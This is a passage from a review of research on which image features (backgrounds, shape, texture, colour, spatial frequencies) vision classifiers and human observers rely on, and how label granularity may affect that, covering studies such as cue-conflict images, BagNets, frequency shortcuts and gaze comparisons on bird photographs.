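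Shrinking an object both removes detail and exposes more of the background, so this experiment can't separate the two effects. But the smallest objects still contained useful detail. A ResNet-50 initially classified only 11.83% of them correctly when they were centred on random backgrounds. After further training on equal numbers of images of every size, position and type of background, it classified 54.56% correctly, and the difference in accuracy between objects on their own backgrounds and on random ones fell from 34.0 to 7.7 percentage points. Its earlier reliance on the background came largely from its training images, in which objects usually fill about half the picture.

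Fatima and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in existing differences between ImageNet classes. Classes with smaller and less central objects tended to be easier to recognise from the background alone, but the correlation was weak.

A background can mislead a classifier even about classes whose own backgrounds reveal little. In another test, Fatima and colleagues chose nine dog breeds and a turtle that the network rarely recognised without the animal. They put these animals on backgrounds that are strong evidence for other classes, such as volleyball and geyser. With the animals at their largest and in the centre, ConvNeXt's accuracy fell from 83.2% to 45.4%.

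### Easier and harder pairs of classes

Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, kept the number of classes constant and varied how hard they were to tell apart. They used all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with 9,000 training images per pair. They added an artificial shortcut to 30% of those images, either a short coloured line or a faint pattern of noise that differed between the two classes.

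Their aim was to test a correction procedure. A very small network learns the task first, and each image then receives the weight

weight = 1 − probability the small network gives the correct class

The small network can learn little except the shortcut, so most images with a shortcut get a low weight when a larger network trains on them. Dagaev and colleagues measure the benefit by adding the improvement on images with misleading shortcuts to the change on images without shortcuts, which is usually a small loss.

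The procedure generally helped more on harder pairs, meaning those where ordinarily trained networks were less accurate on images without shortcuts. Dagaev and colleagues suggest that on easy pairs, such as frogs and ships, the small network also learns genuine features, so the procedure gives useful images too little weight. The pattern therefore does not show that networks rely more on shortcuts when classes are harder to separate. Accuracy on misleading images after ordinary training, reported separately for each pair, would measure shortcut use more directly. The study also used lines and noise as shortcuts, not natural backgrounds.

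### Why both predictions can hold

In theory, finer tasks could reduce background use, because related classes often share surroundings, or increase it, because the distinguishing marks are harder to see. Xiao and colleagues' relabelling experiment supports the reduction, though the effect was only 2.3 points. The experiments with weak and small objects support the idea that networks use the background more when the object is harder to recognise, but the difficulty in those experiments did not come from finer labels.

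In real fine-grained tasks, both effects can occur together. Relabeling bird photographs with finer classes can make the network depend on a wingtip instead of the whole outline, even though the birds stay the same size. This effect may not be clear in the 144 ImageNet classes, since many of them differ in more than one small mark.

A stronger test would use the same photographs to train some networks on order labels and others on species labels, show the birds at several sizes, and score every network on the same coarse classes with the same replacement backgrounds. It would also need networks trained on the backgrounds alone, to measure how well backgrounds predict each set of labels.

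## Suppressing shape, texture, colour and spatial frequencies

Experiments that replace the background can show whether a network needs the object's surroundings, but not which properties of the object it uses, because a gull's outline, feather texture and leg colour all lie in the same region of a photograph. If finer labels make small details more important, a network that names species should lose more accuracy when those details are removed than one that only separates birds from fish. Most experiments that suppress such properties compare networks with people or with each other, and few vary the labels, so their evidence about label granularity is often indirect.

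### Cue-conflict images

The best-known claim about these properties is that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. They made the images by style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of a second. A ResNet-50 classified an image of a cat with elephant-skin texture as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%, followed by "indri", a lemur, at 26.4% and "black swan" at 9.6%. People tended to classify the images by shape.

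Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues trained the same network design on a version of ImageNet with repainted textures, and it learned to rely on shape. Its preference for texture or shape therefore depended on the training images.

Burgert and colleagues raise several objections to the test. The repainted pictures contained the second object's colours and pieces of its outline as well as its texture. The texture also covered the background, so the network received much more evidence for the texture's class than for the shape's. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. A network that follows texture when the two cues disagree might also still do well on ordinary photographs with the texture removed.

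Cue-conflict images are also poorly suited to fine-grained classes. Herring gulls and black-backed gulls have much the same outline, so giving one the other's feathers doesn't create a conflict between shape and texture. Burgert and colleagues note that the method does not carry over to tasks such as telling flowers apart. Some of Burgert and colleagues' objections may also apply to the test in which Ahn and colleagues found that classifiers gave more shape-based answers after training first on broad labels and then on everyday ones.

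### Removing one property at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead shuffled image tiles, smoothed surfaces or removed colour, and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories, such as dog and airplane. Shuffling a three-by-three grid of tiles disrupted an object's overall shape, and shuffling a six-by-six grid disrupted local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel.

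Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose from 16 written category names. A network's answer counted as correct only if the right category's total probability exceeded 0.5. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
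| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training methods | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without texture and 92% without colour, but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict test may have made this reliance look like a preference for texture. When they removed two of the three properties, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

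Part of the loss attributed to local shape comes from the artificial edges between shuffled tiles. To test this, the researchers copied the edges onto intact photographs. With an eight-by-eight grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its original accuracy when only the edges were added and 7% when the tiles were shuffled. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% with the edges and 35% with shuffling. The added edges also interrupt some real contours, so this control doesn't fully separate their effect from that of disrupted shape, but the standard network's 28% probably overstates how much it relies on local shape.

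With local shape suppressed, a ResNet-50 kept 28% of its performance under older training methods and 62% under newer ones, with no change to the architecture. An experiment that compares coarse and fine labels therefore has to use the same training methods for both, or a difference in training could look like an effect of the labels.

### Sixteen categories and a thousand classes

Burgert and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and averaged the share of accuracy it kept on each class. They do not compare these averages with the results for 16 categories, but a rough comparison is possible. The table includes a second scoring rule they tried on the 16 categories, which accepts the most probable answer even when its probability is low.

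| Test of the standard ResNet-50 | Kept without local shape | Kept without texture |
|---|---|---|
| 16 categories, probability above 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| 16 categories, most probable answer | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 classes | 0.24 | 0.62 |

Classifiers seem to rely more on texture when they must give more specific answers. From the first row to the last, the score without texture falls from 0.80 to 0.62, while the score without local shape hardly changes. A plausible reason is that smoothing a retriever's coat may hide its breed but still leave it recognisable as a dog.

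However, the scoring rules could explain this pattern. Accuracy on 1,000 classes usually counts only the most probable answer, so the second row is the better comparison. From that row to 1,000 classes, the score falls by about a third when local shape is suppressed and by about a quarter when texture is suppressed. Finer classification therefore seems more sensitive to suppression in general, but not especially dependent on texture.

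The photographs differ too. For the 16 categories, the researchers mostly chose images that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, so these images could lose more evidence before the network's answer changed. Accuracy on the unaltered images was about 95% for the 16 categories and 74% for the 1,000 classes. Using the same photographs for both tasks would remove this difference, but the test would still compare one network on two tasks rather than networks trained on different sets of labels.

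Most individual classes follow the overall order. Local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of the 1,000 classes, and texture mattered more than colour for 78%. The classes most dependent on texture include the Chesapeake Bay retriever, a rattlesnake, an alligator, the stingray, a mushroom and the bath towel. The retriever fits the idea that fine distinctions need texture, because ImageNet contains other retrievers with a similar build, but the bath towel doesn't, because a towel has few visible features other than its texture.

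Classifiers rely unusually little on local shape to recognise classes such as corn, spider's web, zebra, guacamole and Appenzeller. The paper describes Appenzeller as a cheese, but in ImageNet it is a breed of dog, so dog breeds appear among both kinds of exception. An average over all dog breeds would be better evidence than a few striking examples.

### Coarse and fine-grained datasets

The paper's other tests include coarse and fine-grained datasets. STL10 has ten broad classes, Flowers102 has 102 kinds of flower, and Oxford-IIIT Pet has 37 breeds of cat and dog. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on each dataset, starting some from random weights and others from weights pretrained on ImageNet. They compared the datasets by retained performance, which accounts for chance-level performance.

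In the networks pretrained on ImageNet, disrupting shape did the most damage on all three datasets, removing colour did a little, and reducing texture had almost no effect. The flower and pet networks did not stand out from the STL10 network, which suggests that fine labels don't always make texture or colour essential. However, as in the iNatLoc500 experiment, pretraining on ImageNet's fine classes may have hidden some effects of the new labels.

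Networks trained from random weights depended more on texture and colour. When the researchers shuffled the tiles strongly, several of these networks kept more accuracy than their pretrained counterparts, most clearly on Flowers102. They may have used petal colours and textures, which survive shuffling. But this is weak evidence for an effect of fine labels, because the paper highlights this result for the flowers and not for the equally fine-grained pets. The networks' original accuracy also varied greatly, at 78% on STL10, 62% on the pets and 52% on the flowers.

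### Medical and satellite images

The features a network relies on can depend as much on the subject of the images as on the labels. Burgert and colleagues tested networks on five medical datasets, including blood cells, skin conditions, tissue samples and chest X-rays. Removing colour lowered accuracy substantially on most of them, though not on the X-rays, which were already grey. Reducing texture had a moderate effect on the tissue and blood-cell datasets and little effect on the images of skin and retinas.

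On all five datasets of satellite and aerial photographs, accuracy fell substantially without texture and noticeably without colour, and it depended less on local shape than in ordinary photographs. Many of the classes, such as fields and residential areas, are repeated surface patterns with no characteristic outline. A coarse distinction between farmland and housing could therefore depend more on texture than a fine distinction between two birds with different bills.

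The features a network starts with also affect the result. When the satellite networks started from ImageNet weights, the damage from disrupting shape rose by up to 7%, and the damage from removing texture or colour fell by up to 20%. Comparisons of label levels should therefore use images from one domain and networks with the same starting point.

### Small patches can be enough

A network can distinguish many classes without using the overall arrangement of an object's parts. In *Approximating CNNs with bag-of-local-features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) changed a ResNet-50 so that each of its final features responds to only one small square patch of the image. Their networks, called BagNets, calculate a score for every class from each patch and average the scores over the image, so the arrangement of the patches does not affect the prediction.

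With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of a standard image, a BagNet had the correct class among its five most probable answers for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%. Small details can support a task with 1,000 classes, many of them closely related. But a top-five score can overstate how well a network separates similar classes, because a network that confuses similar dog breeds may still have the right one among its five answers.

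The most informative patches were sometimes shortcuts. A BagNet recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers often hold up their catch for the camera. It recognised flamingos by their beaks, which led to confusion with storks.

Ordinary networks may combine distant parts of an image in ways that BagNets cannot. Brendel and Bethge found that VGG-16, an older convolutional network, was 90.1% accurate on the original images and 79.4% accurate after they scrambled the images into textures. VGG-16 also showed little interaction between parts of an image more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more of this interaction, so a BagNet's success does not mean that every classifier works from isolated patches.

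### What spatial frequencies are

Spatial frequency is the number of times brightness rises and falls over a given distance. Broad areas of light and dark have low frequencies, and fine stripes have high ones. If a bird's breast has alternating dark and light bars, each 8 pixels wide, the pattern repeats every 16 pixels. In an image 224 pixels wide, that is a frequency of 14 cycles per image. A pattern needs at least two pixels per cycle, so the highest possible frequency across the image's width is 112 cycles per image.

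The Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves with different frequencies and directions. Researchers can filter the image by deleting some of the waves and adding up the rest. Keeping only the low frequencies blurs the image, which removes a bird's feather markings but leaves its rough outline. Keeping only the high frequencies leaves edges and fine patterns.

Frequencies do not correspond neatly to shape and texture. A sharp outline contains high frequencies, and a coarse texture such as wide stripes can have fairly low ones. Filtering therefore complements tile shuffling and smoothing but doesn't isolate shape or texture any better.

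*A Computational Approach towards Visual Object Recognition at Taxonomic Levels of Concepts* (Sadeghi, Nadjar Araabi and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2015) also links frequencies to category levels, using hand-designed features instead of trained neural networks. It uses overall frequency measurements to separate natural from artificial objects, silhouettes to separate animals from plants, and finer details to identify individual kinds such as cougars and sunflowers. The first two sets of features worked well. But because the researchers chose the features for each level, the results don't show which features a network would learn from each set of labels.

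### How researchers find frequency shortcuts

A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that is enough for a network to recognise a class. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, looked for such shortcuts in networks trained on ten ImageNet classes. They removed one frequency at a time from the images of a class and recorded how much the loss rose. Then they filtered every class's images to keep only the 5% of frequencies whose removal had raised the loss most, and tested the network on the filtered images.

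They looked for two signs of a shortcut: the network still recognises many images of the class, and it assigns many images of other classes to that class. With the zebra's frequencies, a ResNet-18 recognised 80% of zebras and labelled about 12% of the other images "zebra". With the container ship's frequencies, it recognised 54% of container ships and mislabelled 19% of the other images as container ships. With the wagon's frequencies, it recognised no wagons.

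The network's shortcut for recognising zebras appears to be their stripes, since it classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra with high confidence. Shortcuts could also involve shape. After training on images with repainted textures, a ResNet-18 lost most of its zebra shortcut but gained a strong one for the Siamese cat.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much a class's frequencies differ from those of the other classes. For class c and frequency f, their score is

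score(c, f) = number of classes with less energy than c at f − number of classes with more

where energy is the average strength of that frequency in a class's images. Zebras scored high at middle and high frequencies, and the network learned to identify them early in training. In artificial images, networks also learned the class with the most distinctive frequencies first, whether those frequencies were low or high.

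Because the score compares classes, changing the label set can change a class's score even if its images stay the same. The zebra is the only striped animal among the ten classes. If the task were to separate several species of zebra, stripes of similar width would give them similar scores at those frequencies, and the presence of stripes would no longer be enough to tell them apart. The network might then need the exact spacing of the stripes or the shape of the ears. This follows from the formula, but the researchers did not test it with sibling classes.

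### Whether more classes produce more frequency shortcuts

In 2023, the researchers expected shortcut learning to be more severe in datasets with more classes, because networks would learn quick solutions to a harder problem. They did not test this, partly because their method was too slow for a large dataset. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) estimated that the earlier method would take about 8,500 hours on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and developed one that took 220 hours.

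The faster method divides the frequencies into large blocks and tries many random selections, each containing 60% of the blocks. For each class, it keeps the selections that give the lowest loss, divides them into smaller blocks and repeats the search. After six rounds, about 5% (0.6⁶) of the frequencies remain. Testing frequencies in groups can also reveal combinations that the earlier method missed.

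On the ten-class dataset, a ResNet-18 recognised more than 60% of the filtered images for six classes, and a ResNet-50 did so for five. On all 1,000 classes, they reached that level for only 16 and 18 classes respectively, less than 2% of the total. A vision transformer reached it for 30 classes, and CCT, a compact transformer, for 88. These proportions are the opposite of what the researchers predicted in 2023.

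The comparison doesn't prove that more classes reduce frequency shortcuts, though. Recognising 60% of filtered images is easier with ten possible answers than with 1,000, and the networks were also more accurate on the ten-class dataset before filtering. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their search of the larger dataset may have missed some strong shortcuts, because they limited the number of selections to save time.

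The 2025 count also does not account for how often the network gives the same answer to filtered images of other classes. In the 2023 study, for example, the network trained on repainted textures recognised 98% of Siamese cats from their strongest frequencies, but it also labelled 55% of the other images "Siamese cat". A network with few classes may have a default answer for unfamiliar pictures, and the count would include that answer as a shortcut.

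Similarity between the classes is another possible explanation. The ten classes include an airliner, a frog and a container ship, which look very different, while the full dataset contains many similar animals. A few frequencies may distinguish a frog from an airliner but not from other kinds of frog. Neither study changed similarity while keeping the number of classes fixed, so the separate effects of similarity and class number remain unknown.

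A network with a strong frequency shortcut may also use other evidence. At the strictest threshold, ResNet-18 had only one shortcut class, "window screen". It recognised 94% of the filtered images in that class but 66% of the complete ones, so other content in the complete images seems to have misled it. CCT did better on the complete images of its strongest shortcut classes, so it must have used something beyond the selected frequencies.

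### Training first on blurred photographs

Researchers can limit which spatial frequencies a network sees early in training, instead of removing frequencies from the test images. Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023), in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, did this to study why human infants are born with blurry vision. Their experiment also separates everyday, basic-level categories, such as "dog" or "bird", from more specific, subordinate-level ones, such as a breed or species. Objects in the same basic-level category tend to share an outline, which blurring preserves, so the researchers expected early blur to help networks learn these categories.

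They trained ResNet-50 networks on ecoset, a collection of photographs in more than 500 basic-level categories. Some networks trained on sharp images throughout, while others started with blurred images that became sharper over the first 50 passes through the training data. The researchers repeated each condition ten times, in colour and in grey. Networks that started with blur became more accurate than those trained only on sharp images when the images were grey, but blur helped little when they were in colour.

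Jinsi and colleagues then trained the networks further on sharp ImageNet photographs and labelled each of the 1,000 classes by hand as basic or subordinate. Among the networks first trained on grey images, those whose training images had lost their blur at a steady rate were the most accurate at both levels. Their advantage at the subordinate level was somewhat unexpected, because subordinate categories depend more on fine details. Jinsi and colleagues suggest that features learned for "dog" are also a useful starting point for recognising breeds.

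The benefit was less apparent when the researchers used a schedule to adjust the size of the training steps, possibly because this left less room for improvement. Grey images also remove colour, which networks might otherwise use instead of shape or texture. The result therefore doesn't show that blur generally helps networks learn either kind of category.

Jinsi and colleagues measured accuracy but did not test which frequencies the finished networks used. The networks could have kept the broad features from early training or replaced them while learning from sharp photographs. Testing them on filtered images, with separate scores for the basic and subordinate classes, would show which happened. The test would also need to account for some subordinate classes being the only members of their basic category in ImageNet, because a network can recognise these without making a fine distinction.

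## Comparisons with human observers

People's judgments of similarity match networks trained on broad categories better than networks trained on narrow ones, and people lose less accuracy than networks when researchers alter a picture's shape, texture or colour. Researchers did not vary how specific people's answers had to be in either comparison. Psychologists have studied that separately by asking people for broader or narrower answers about the same pictures.

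### Three levels of category

A Dalmatian is also a dog and a living thing. Psychologists call "dog" the basic-level category, "Dalmatian" a subordinate one and "living thing" a superordinate one. In 1976, Eleanor Rosch and colleagues found that people classify typical objects fastest at the basic level. As D'Lauro and colleagues (2008) describe the result, people were quickest with "dog" and slower with both "Dalmatian" and "living thing". Later work suggests that "Dalmatian" is slower because telling a Dalmatian from other dogs takes further analysis of the picture, and that "living thing" is slower because it takes knowledge about dogs.

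The outline that all airplanes share can't distinguish one airplane from another. Harel and Bentin (2009), in *Stimulus Type, Level of Categorization, and Spatial-Frequencies Utilization*, argue that subordinate categorization therefore needs more exact information, such as the precise shape of the parts or the distances between them.

If difficulty is measured by response time, the broadest question is therefore not the easiest for people, but on iNatLoc500 the networks' accuracy generally rose as the labels became coarser. The order for people can also change with viewing time and expertise. Mack and Palmeri (2015), in *The Dynamics of Categorization*, note that people who see a picture for less than 30 milliseconds recognise an animal faster than they recognise a dog. According to *A perceptual field test in object experts using gaze-contingent eye tracking*, birdwatchers and dog judges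 recognise objects in their own field at a more specific level than other people do.

Some of these differences may come from how alike the categories look rather than from their level. Brown University (2015) reports an experiment in which a computational model scored how easy pictures were to tell apart, and people were faster and more accurate on pictures with higher scores. The researchers then gave 24 more people a superordinate task (human-made or natural scenes) and a basic-level task (such as desert or beach). They arranged the pictures so that the superordinate task was easier for only half of them.

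### Fine categories and fine detail

If people recognise dogs by their outline and breeds by small details, blurring a picture should impair breed recognition more than dog recognition. Collin and McMullen tested this in 2005 with pictures of animals and vehicles. People read a category name, then saw a picture and judged whether it matched. Some pictures were complete, some contained only low spatial frequencies and some only high ones.

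Harel and Bentin report that filtering hardly affected answers to "animal" or "dog", but that people were slower and less accurate with "collie" when they saw only the low frequencies. *Task and Spatial Frequency Modulations of Object Processing* reports that low-frequency pictures also impaired basic-level answers, such as "dog". Both accounts agree that filtering made little difference to "animal" and that losing the fine detail made "collie" harder.

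In their own experiment, Harel and Bentin had 22 students categorize the same faces, cars and airplanes at a basic level and at a more specific one. For instance, a student might decide in one session whether a picture showed an airplane, and in another whether it showed a combat jet. Removing the low spatial frequencies impaired basic-level answers about airplanes as much as removing the high ones did. When students had to identify the type of airplane, removing the high frequencies did more harm.

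For faces, however, removing the low frequencies impaired people's answers both when they had to recognise a face and when they had to say if it was Chinese or Israeli. Removing the high frequencies had no noticeable effect on either task. A more specific classification therefore doesn't always depend on finer visual detail. Harel and Bentin suggest that people judge faces mainly by their overall shape and the arrangement of their details.

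The filters also left a large gap between the low-frequency pictures, which kept only frequencies below about 10 cycles per image, and the high-frequency pictures, which kept only those above about 65. *Affective and contextual values modulate spatial frequency use in object recognition* criticizes this gap and adds that researchers disagree on what counts as a low frequency, with limits ranging from 5 to 15 cycles per object.

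*Object Categorization in Finer Levels Relies More on Higher Spatial Frequencies* (Ashtiani et al., 2017) included a middle band of spatial frequencies and used pictures of cars, ducks, pigeons, cats and dogs. Low frequencies alone were enough for accurate superordinate answers, but not for basic or subordinate ones. With only low or middle frequencies, people were more accurate at the basic than the subordinate level. This is the clearest evidence here that people need more detail as labels become finer, though it comes from only five kinds of object.

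The pattern may not extend to every set of categories. *Categorical and coordinate processing in object recognition depends on different spatial frequencies* reports results that conflict with Collin and McMullen's, and suggests that the two studies defined category levels differently. Collin and McMullen's subordinate categories included "ladybug" and "mosquito", which hardly resemble each other.

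Biederman, Subramaniam and colleagues argue that the term "subordinate" covers tasks with little in common, such as telling a round table from a square one, a Mazda from a Ford, or a 3/8-inch drill bit from a 1/4-inch one. Heavy blurring would leave the table's shape recognizable but might hide the difference between the drill bits. Large and McMullen (2006) caution that similarity within a category also affects people's performance. For both people and networks, the level of a label is only a rough guide to how much detail is needed to assign it.

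### Random windows and unnoticed changes

Filtering removes detail from the whole picture, so it can't show which part of a bird people use. In 2001, Gosselin and Schyns introduced Bubbles, a method for finding such parts. It covers the picture except for a few small windows at random positions that change from trial to trial. The researcher then checks which positions were visible more often when people answered correctly.

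Suppose someone tries to identify the gull in each of 200 partly covered photographs and gets 150 right. The head is visible in half of the photographs, and so is the wing.

| Region | Correct when visible | Correct when covered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 30 points |
| Wing | 76 of 100 | 74 of 100 | 2 points |

In this invented example, the person relies on the head. Repeating the test with the question "bird or fish?" would show whether the person relies on the wing instead when the task is broader. A network can classify the same covered photographs, so the test can also compare people with networks. As with other masking tests, the result may not hold for uncovered photographs.

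The frequency study that criticised fixed filters also used random sampling, but it sampled spatial frequencies instead of positions. This avoids having to set a boundary between low and high frequencies in advance.

Both methods change the question or the picture for someone who already knows the categories. In *Blind to object changes*, Archambault, O'Donnell and Schyns (1999) instead studied how people had learned the categories. Their two experiments examined whether learning to categorise an object at a general or a specific level influences which of its properties people perceive. They conclude that it does, and that people can even be blind to changes in the object as a result. This is the closest human counterpart to relabelling a network's training images, because the object stays the same and the learned category differs. However, failing to notice a change is weaker evidence than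 a wrong classification, since people may register a property without remembering it.

### What gaze records

Most direct comparisons between people and networks use eye movements. People see sharply only in a small area at the centre of their gaze, so they move their eyes to gather detail from one place after another. A standard convolutional network processes the whole image at once. It therefore still processed the dark areas on its attribution map, but they contributed little to the class score.

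People can also use evidence that their gaze doesn't reveal. *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues, 2023) explains that people can grasp a scene's general meaning without moving their eyes. They may recognise a desert from its overall colour and layout while looking at a single rock. People also tend to look at faces and the centre of a picture, even when neither helps with the task.

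The level of a category label affects how people move their eyes when searching for an object. Yu, Maxfield and Zelinsky had people search for objects from 68 categories after a cue at one of the three levels. Subordinate cues guided people's eyes to the object best, but once people were looking at the object, they confirmed its category fastest if the cue had been basic-level. Their computer model, which extracts features that are consistent across pictures of a category, extracted more of them for more specific categories. This explains how a specific label helps people find an object, but not which part of the object they use to identify it.

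### Where people look when they compare birds

In *Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification*, Rong, Xu and colleagues (2021) recorded gaze for all 11,788 photographs in CUB. Their 25 participants knew little about birds. On each trial, a participant studied a photograph from each of two similar species, such as the barn swallow and the tree swallow, for as long as they liked. They then saw a new photograph for three seconds and chose its species. Five people viewed each photograph, and the researchers combined the viewers' gaze into a map that gave more weight to places they looked at longer.

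People mostly looked at the parts that distinguish the two species. The researchers used CUB's annotations to find which of seven body parts differed most between each pair. People looked longest at that part in 84.4% of photographs, compared with the 14% expected from a random choice. The 14% baseline may be too low. Each part's difference score adds up the differences in all its listed attributes, so parts with many attributes tend to score higher, and people may look longest at some of those parts in any task.

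To compare gaze with attribution maps, Rong and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring 5% of pixels in each photograph and trained new networks on what was left. Networks trained on the pixels people had looked at most reached 81% accuracy, compared with about 70% for pixels chosen by four attribution methods. Over the whole range of pixel amounts, gaze had only a slightly higher average score (0.716) than Grad-CAM (0.706), the best of the four methods.

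The gaze pixels therefore contain a lot of information about the species, but this doesn't show that the original network used them. The position of the visible pixels may also have helped. The 200 species formed 100 pairs, and if people looked at the wing for one pair and the throat for another, a new network could use the patch's position to narrow down the species.

The gaze maps correlated at 0.565 with Grad-CAM maps and at 0.546 with Integrated Gradients maps. These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, because any two maps that highlight the bird and ignore the background will correlate. In one photograph, people looked most at white feathers on a black wing, while the network's map highlighted the yellow head. The areas selected from these two maps became similar once they covered a fifth of the picture.

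Rong and colleagues also added to a network's training images close-up crops of the regions people had looked at, which raised its accuracy from 85.58% to 88.00%. Crops chosen by Grad-CAM raised it to 87.68%, so most of the improvement came from adding close-ups rather than from using human gaze to choose them.

One failure shows that the usefulness of the features people look at depends on which species are being compared. The network trained with gaze crops mistook a Caspian tern for an elegant tern because it relied on the feet instead of the beak. The people had also looked at the feet, whose colour helps to distinguish a Caspian tern from a common or Arctic tern but is poor evidence for distinguishing it from an elegant tern.

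All of these comparisons were between similar species, so they can't show how gaze changes with label granularity. Rong and colleagues chose birds because animals as different as a bear and a horse differ in so many ways that people might look almost anywhere. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which compares the same gaze data with maps from three kinds of network, also suggests that people's gaze may be more scattered when the birds look less alike. Testing the effect of granularity would require people to classify the same photographs at more than one level.

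### Overlap depends on how attention is recorded

The scene study by Müller and colleagues kept the photographs the same and varied how people indicated which areas were relevant. Twenty-five people classified 60 photographs of three types: objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). They first classified the photographs while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The second time, they deliberately looked at the most relevant areas while classifying. The third time, they classified each photograph and then outlined the most relevant area.

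The researchers compared the results with Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet-152, a convolutional network trained on 365 kinds of scene. They kept the top 5% of each map and measured the fraction of that area that two maps shared. For two areas of this size placed at random, the fraction would be about 0.05.

| Maps compared | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gaze and Grad-CAM | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
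| Deliberate gaze and Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Drawing and Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary and deliberate gaze | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

For objects, the areas people draw seem to match the network's much better than the areas they look at. This is partly because people also looked at boats and other distractions, which they left out of their drawings. For landscapes, the overlap between drawings and Grad-CAM is close to chance. Some people outlined all the sand in a desert and others picked an arbitrary patch, so there was no single area for the network to match.

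The results also depend on the measure. When Müller and colleagues correlated the complete maps instead of comparing the top 5%, drawings still matched Grad-CAM better than gaze did, with correlations of 0.54 against 0.28 and 0.29, but the type of image no longer made a significant difference. A study could therefore find more overlap for birds than for landscapes because of the pictures, the recording method or the measure, even if the people and the network had used the same evidence throughout.

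### People classify the selected segments

Overlap also does not show whether the selected areas are useful. Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* by asking people and the network to classify images from those areas alone. They made four versions of each of the 60 photographs from the scene study, with segments chosen by deliberate gaze, drawing, Grad-CAM or XRAI. In each version, they blacked out everything except the highest-ranked 5%. XRAI divides an image into regions and scores them using Integrated Gradients.

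In the first experiment, 24 people read a label such as "desert", then saw a segment and decided whether it matched. Half of the labels were wrong, chosen at random from the other five classes, so people could often answer by exclusion. Someone who couldn't identify a dark square as a computer monitor could still tell that it didn't come from a desert.

The second experiment, with 24 new people, removed most of these easy cases by always taking the wrong label from the same type of scene. A lighthouse segment might follow the word "windmill" but not "office". Only the wrong labels changed, while the segments and the six classes stayed the same. The table gives the error rate in the first experiment, then in the second.

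| Segments chosen by | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 3.1%, 4.0% | 4.9%, 6.2% | 10.0%, 12.9% | 6.0%, 7.7% |
| Drawing | 4.2%, 4.2% | 4.9%, 9.0% | 12.1%, 10.4% | 7.1%, 7.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 11.9%, 15.0% | 5.4%, 6.0% | 11.3%, 15.0% | 9.5%, 12.0% |
| XRAI | 9.2%, 7.5% | 12.5%, 16.2% | 17.9%, 19.4% | 13.2%, 14.4% |

The average error rate rose from about 9% to 10.5%. Different people took part in each experiment, so some of this small increase could be due to chance. The overall ranking stayed the same, with gaze best, followed by drawing, Grad-CAM and XRAI.

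Müller and colleagues predicted that the harder task would widen the differences between segment types. Within each type of scene, the gap between the best and worst segment types grew, for example from 8.8 to 11.0 points for objects. But averaged over all images, the gap shrank slightly, from 7.2 to 6.7 points, because Grad-CAM did worst on objects and XRAI did worst on the other scenes.

Their more specific predictions held only partly. As they expected, Grad-CAM segments now led to significantly more errors overall than both kinds of human segment. They also expected Grad-CAM to be clearly better than XRAI overall. People responded faster to Grad-CAM segments than to XRAI segments, but did not make significantly fewer errors.

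For objects, Grad-CAM was worst for both speed and errors, as predicted. It often selected the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill, which does little to distinguish the two. XRAI no longer led to significantly more errors on objects than the human segments did. For indoor scenes, XRAI was worst, as predicted, since it often picked out chair seats, table legs or windows, which appear in both offices and dining rooms. For landscapes, XRAI had the highest error rate, but it was not significantly higher than Grad-CAM's.

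A region that is good enough for an easy comparison can fail in a harder one. The experiment made the wrong answers more similar without making the labels more specific, so it provides evidence about the effect of difficulty but not about the effect of label granularity.

### The network classifies the same segments

The network did best with segments drawn by people, although Müller and colleagues had expected it to do better with segments from its own attribution maps than with those chosen by people. For objects, the correct class was among its five most probable answers for 80% of the drawn segments, 50% of the XRAI segments, 35% of the gaze segments and 30% of the Grad-CAM segments. The figure was at most 15% for landscapes and zero for indoor scenes.

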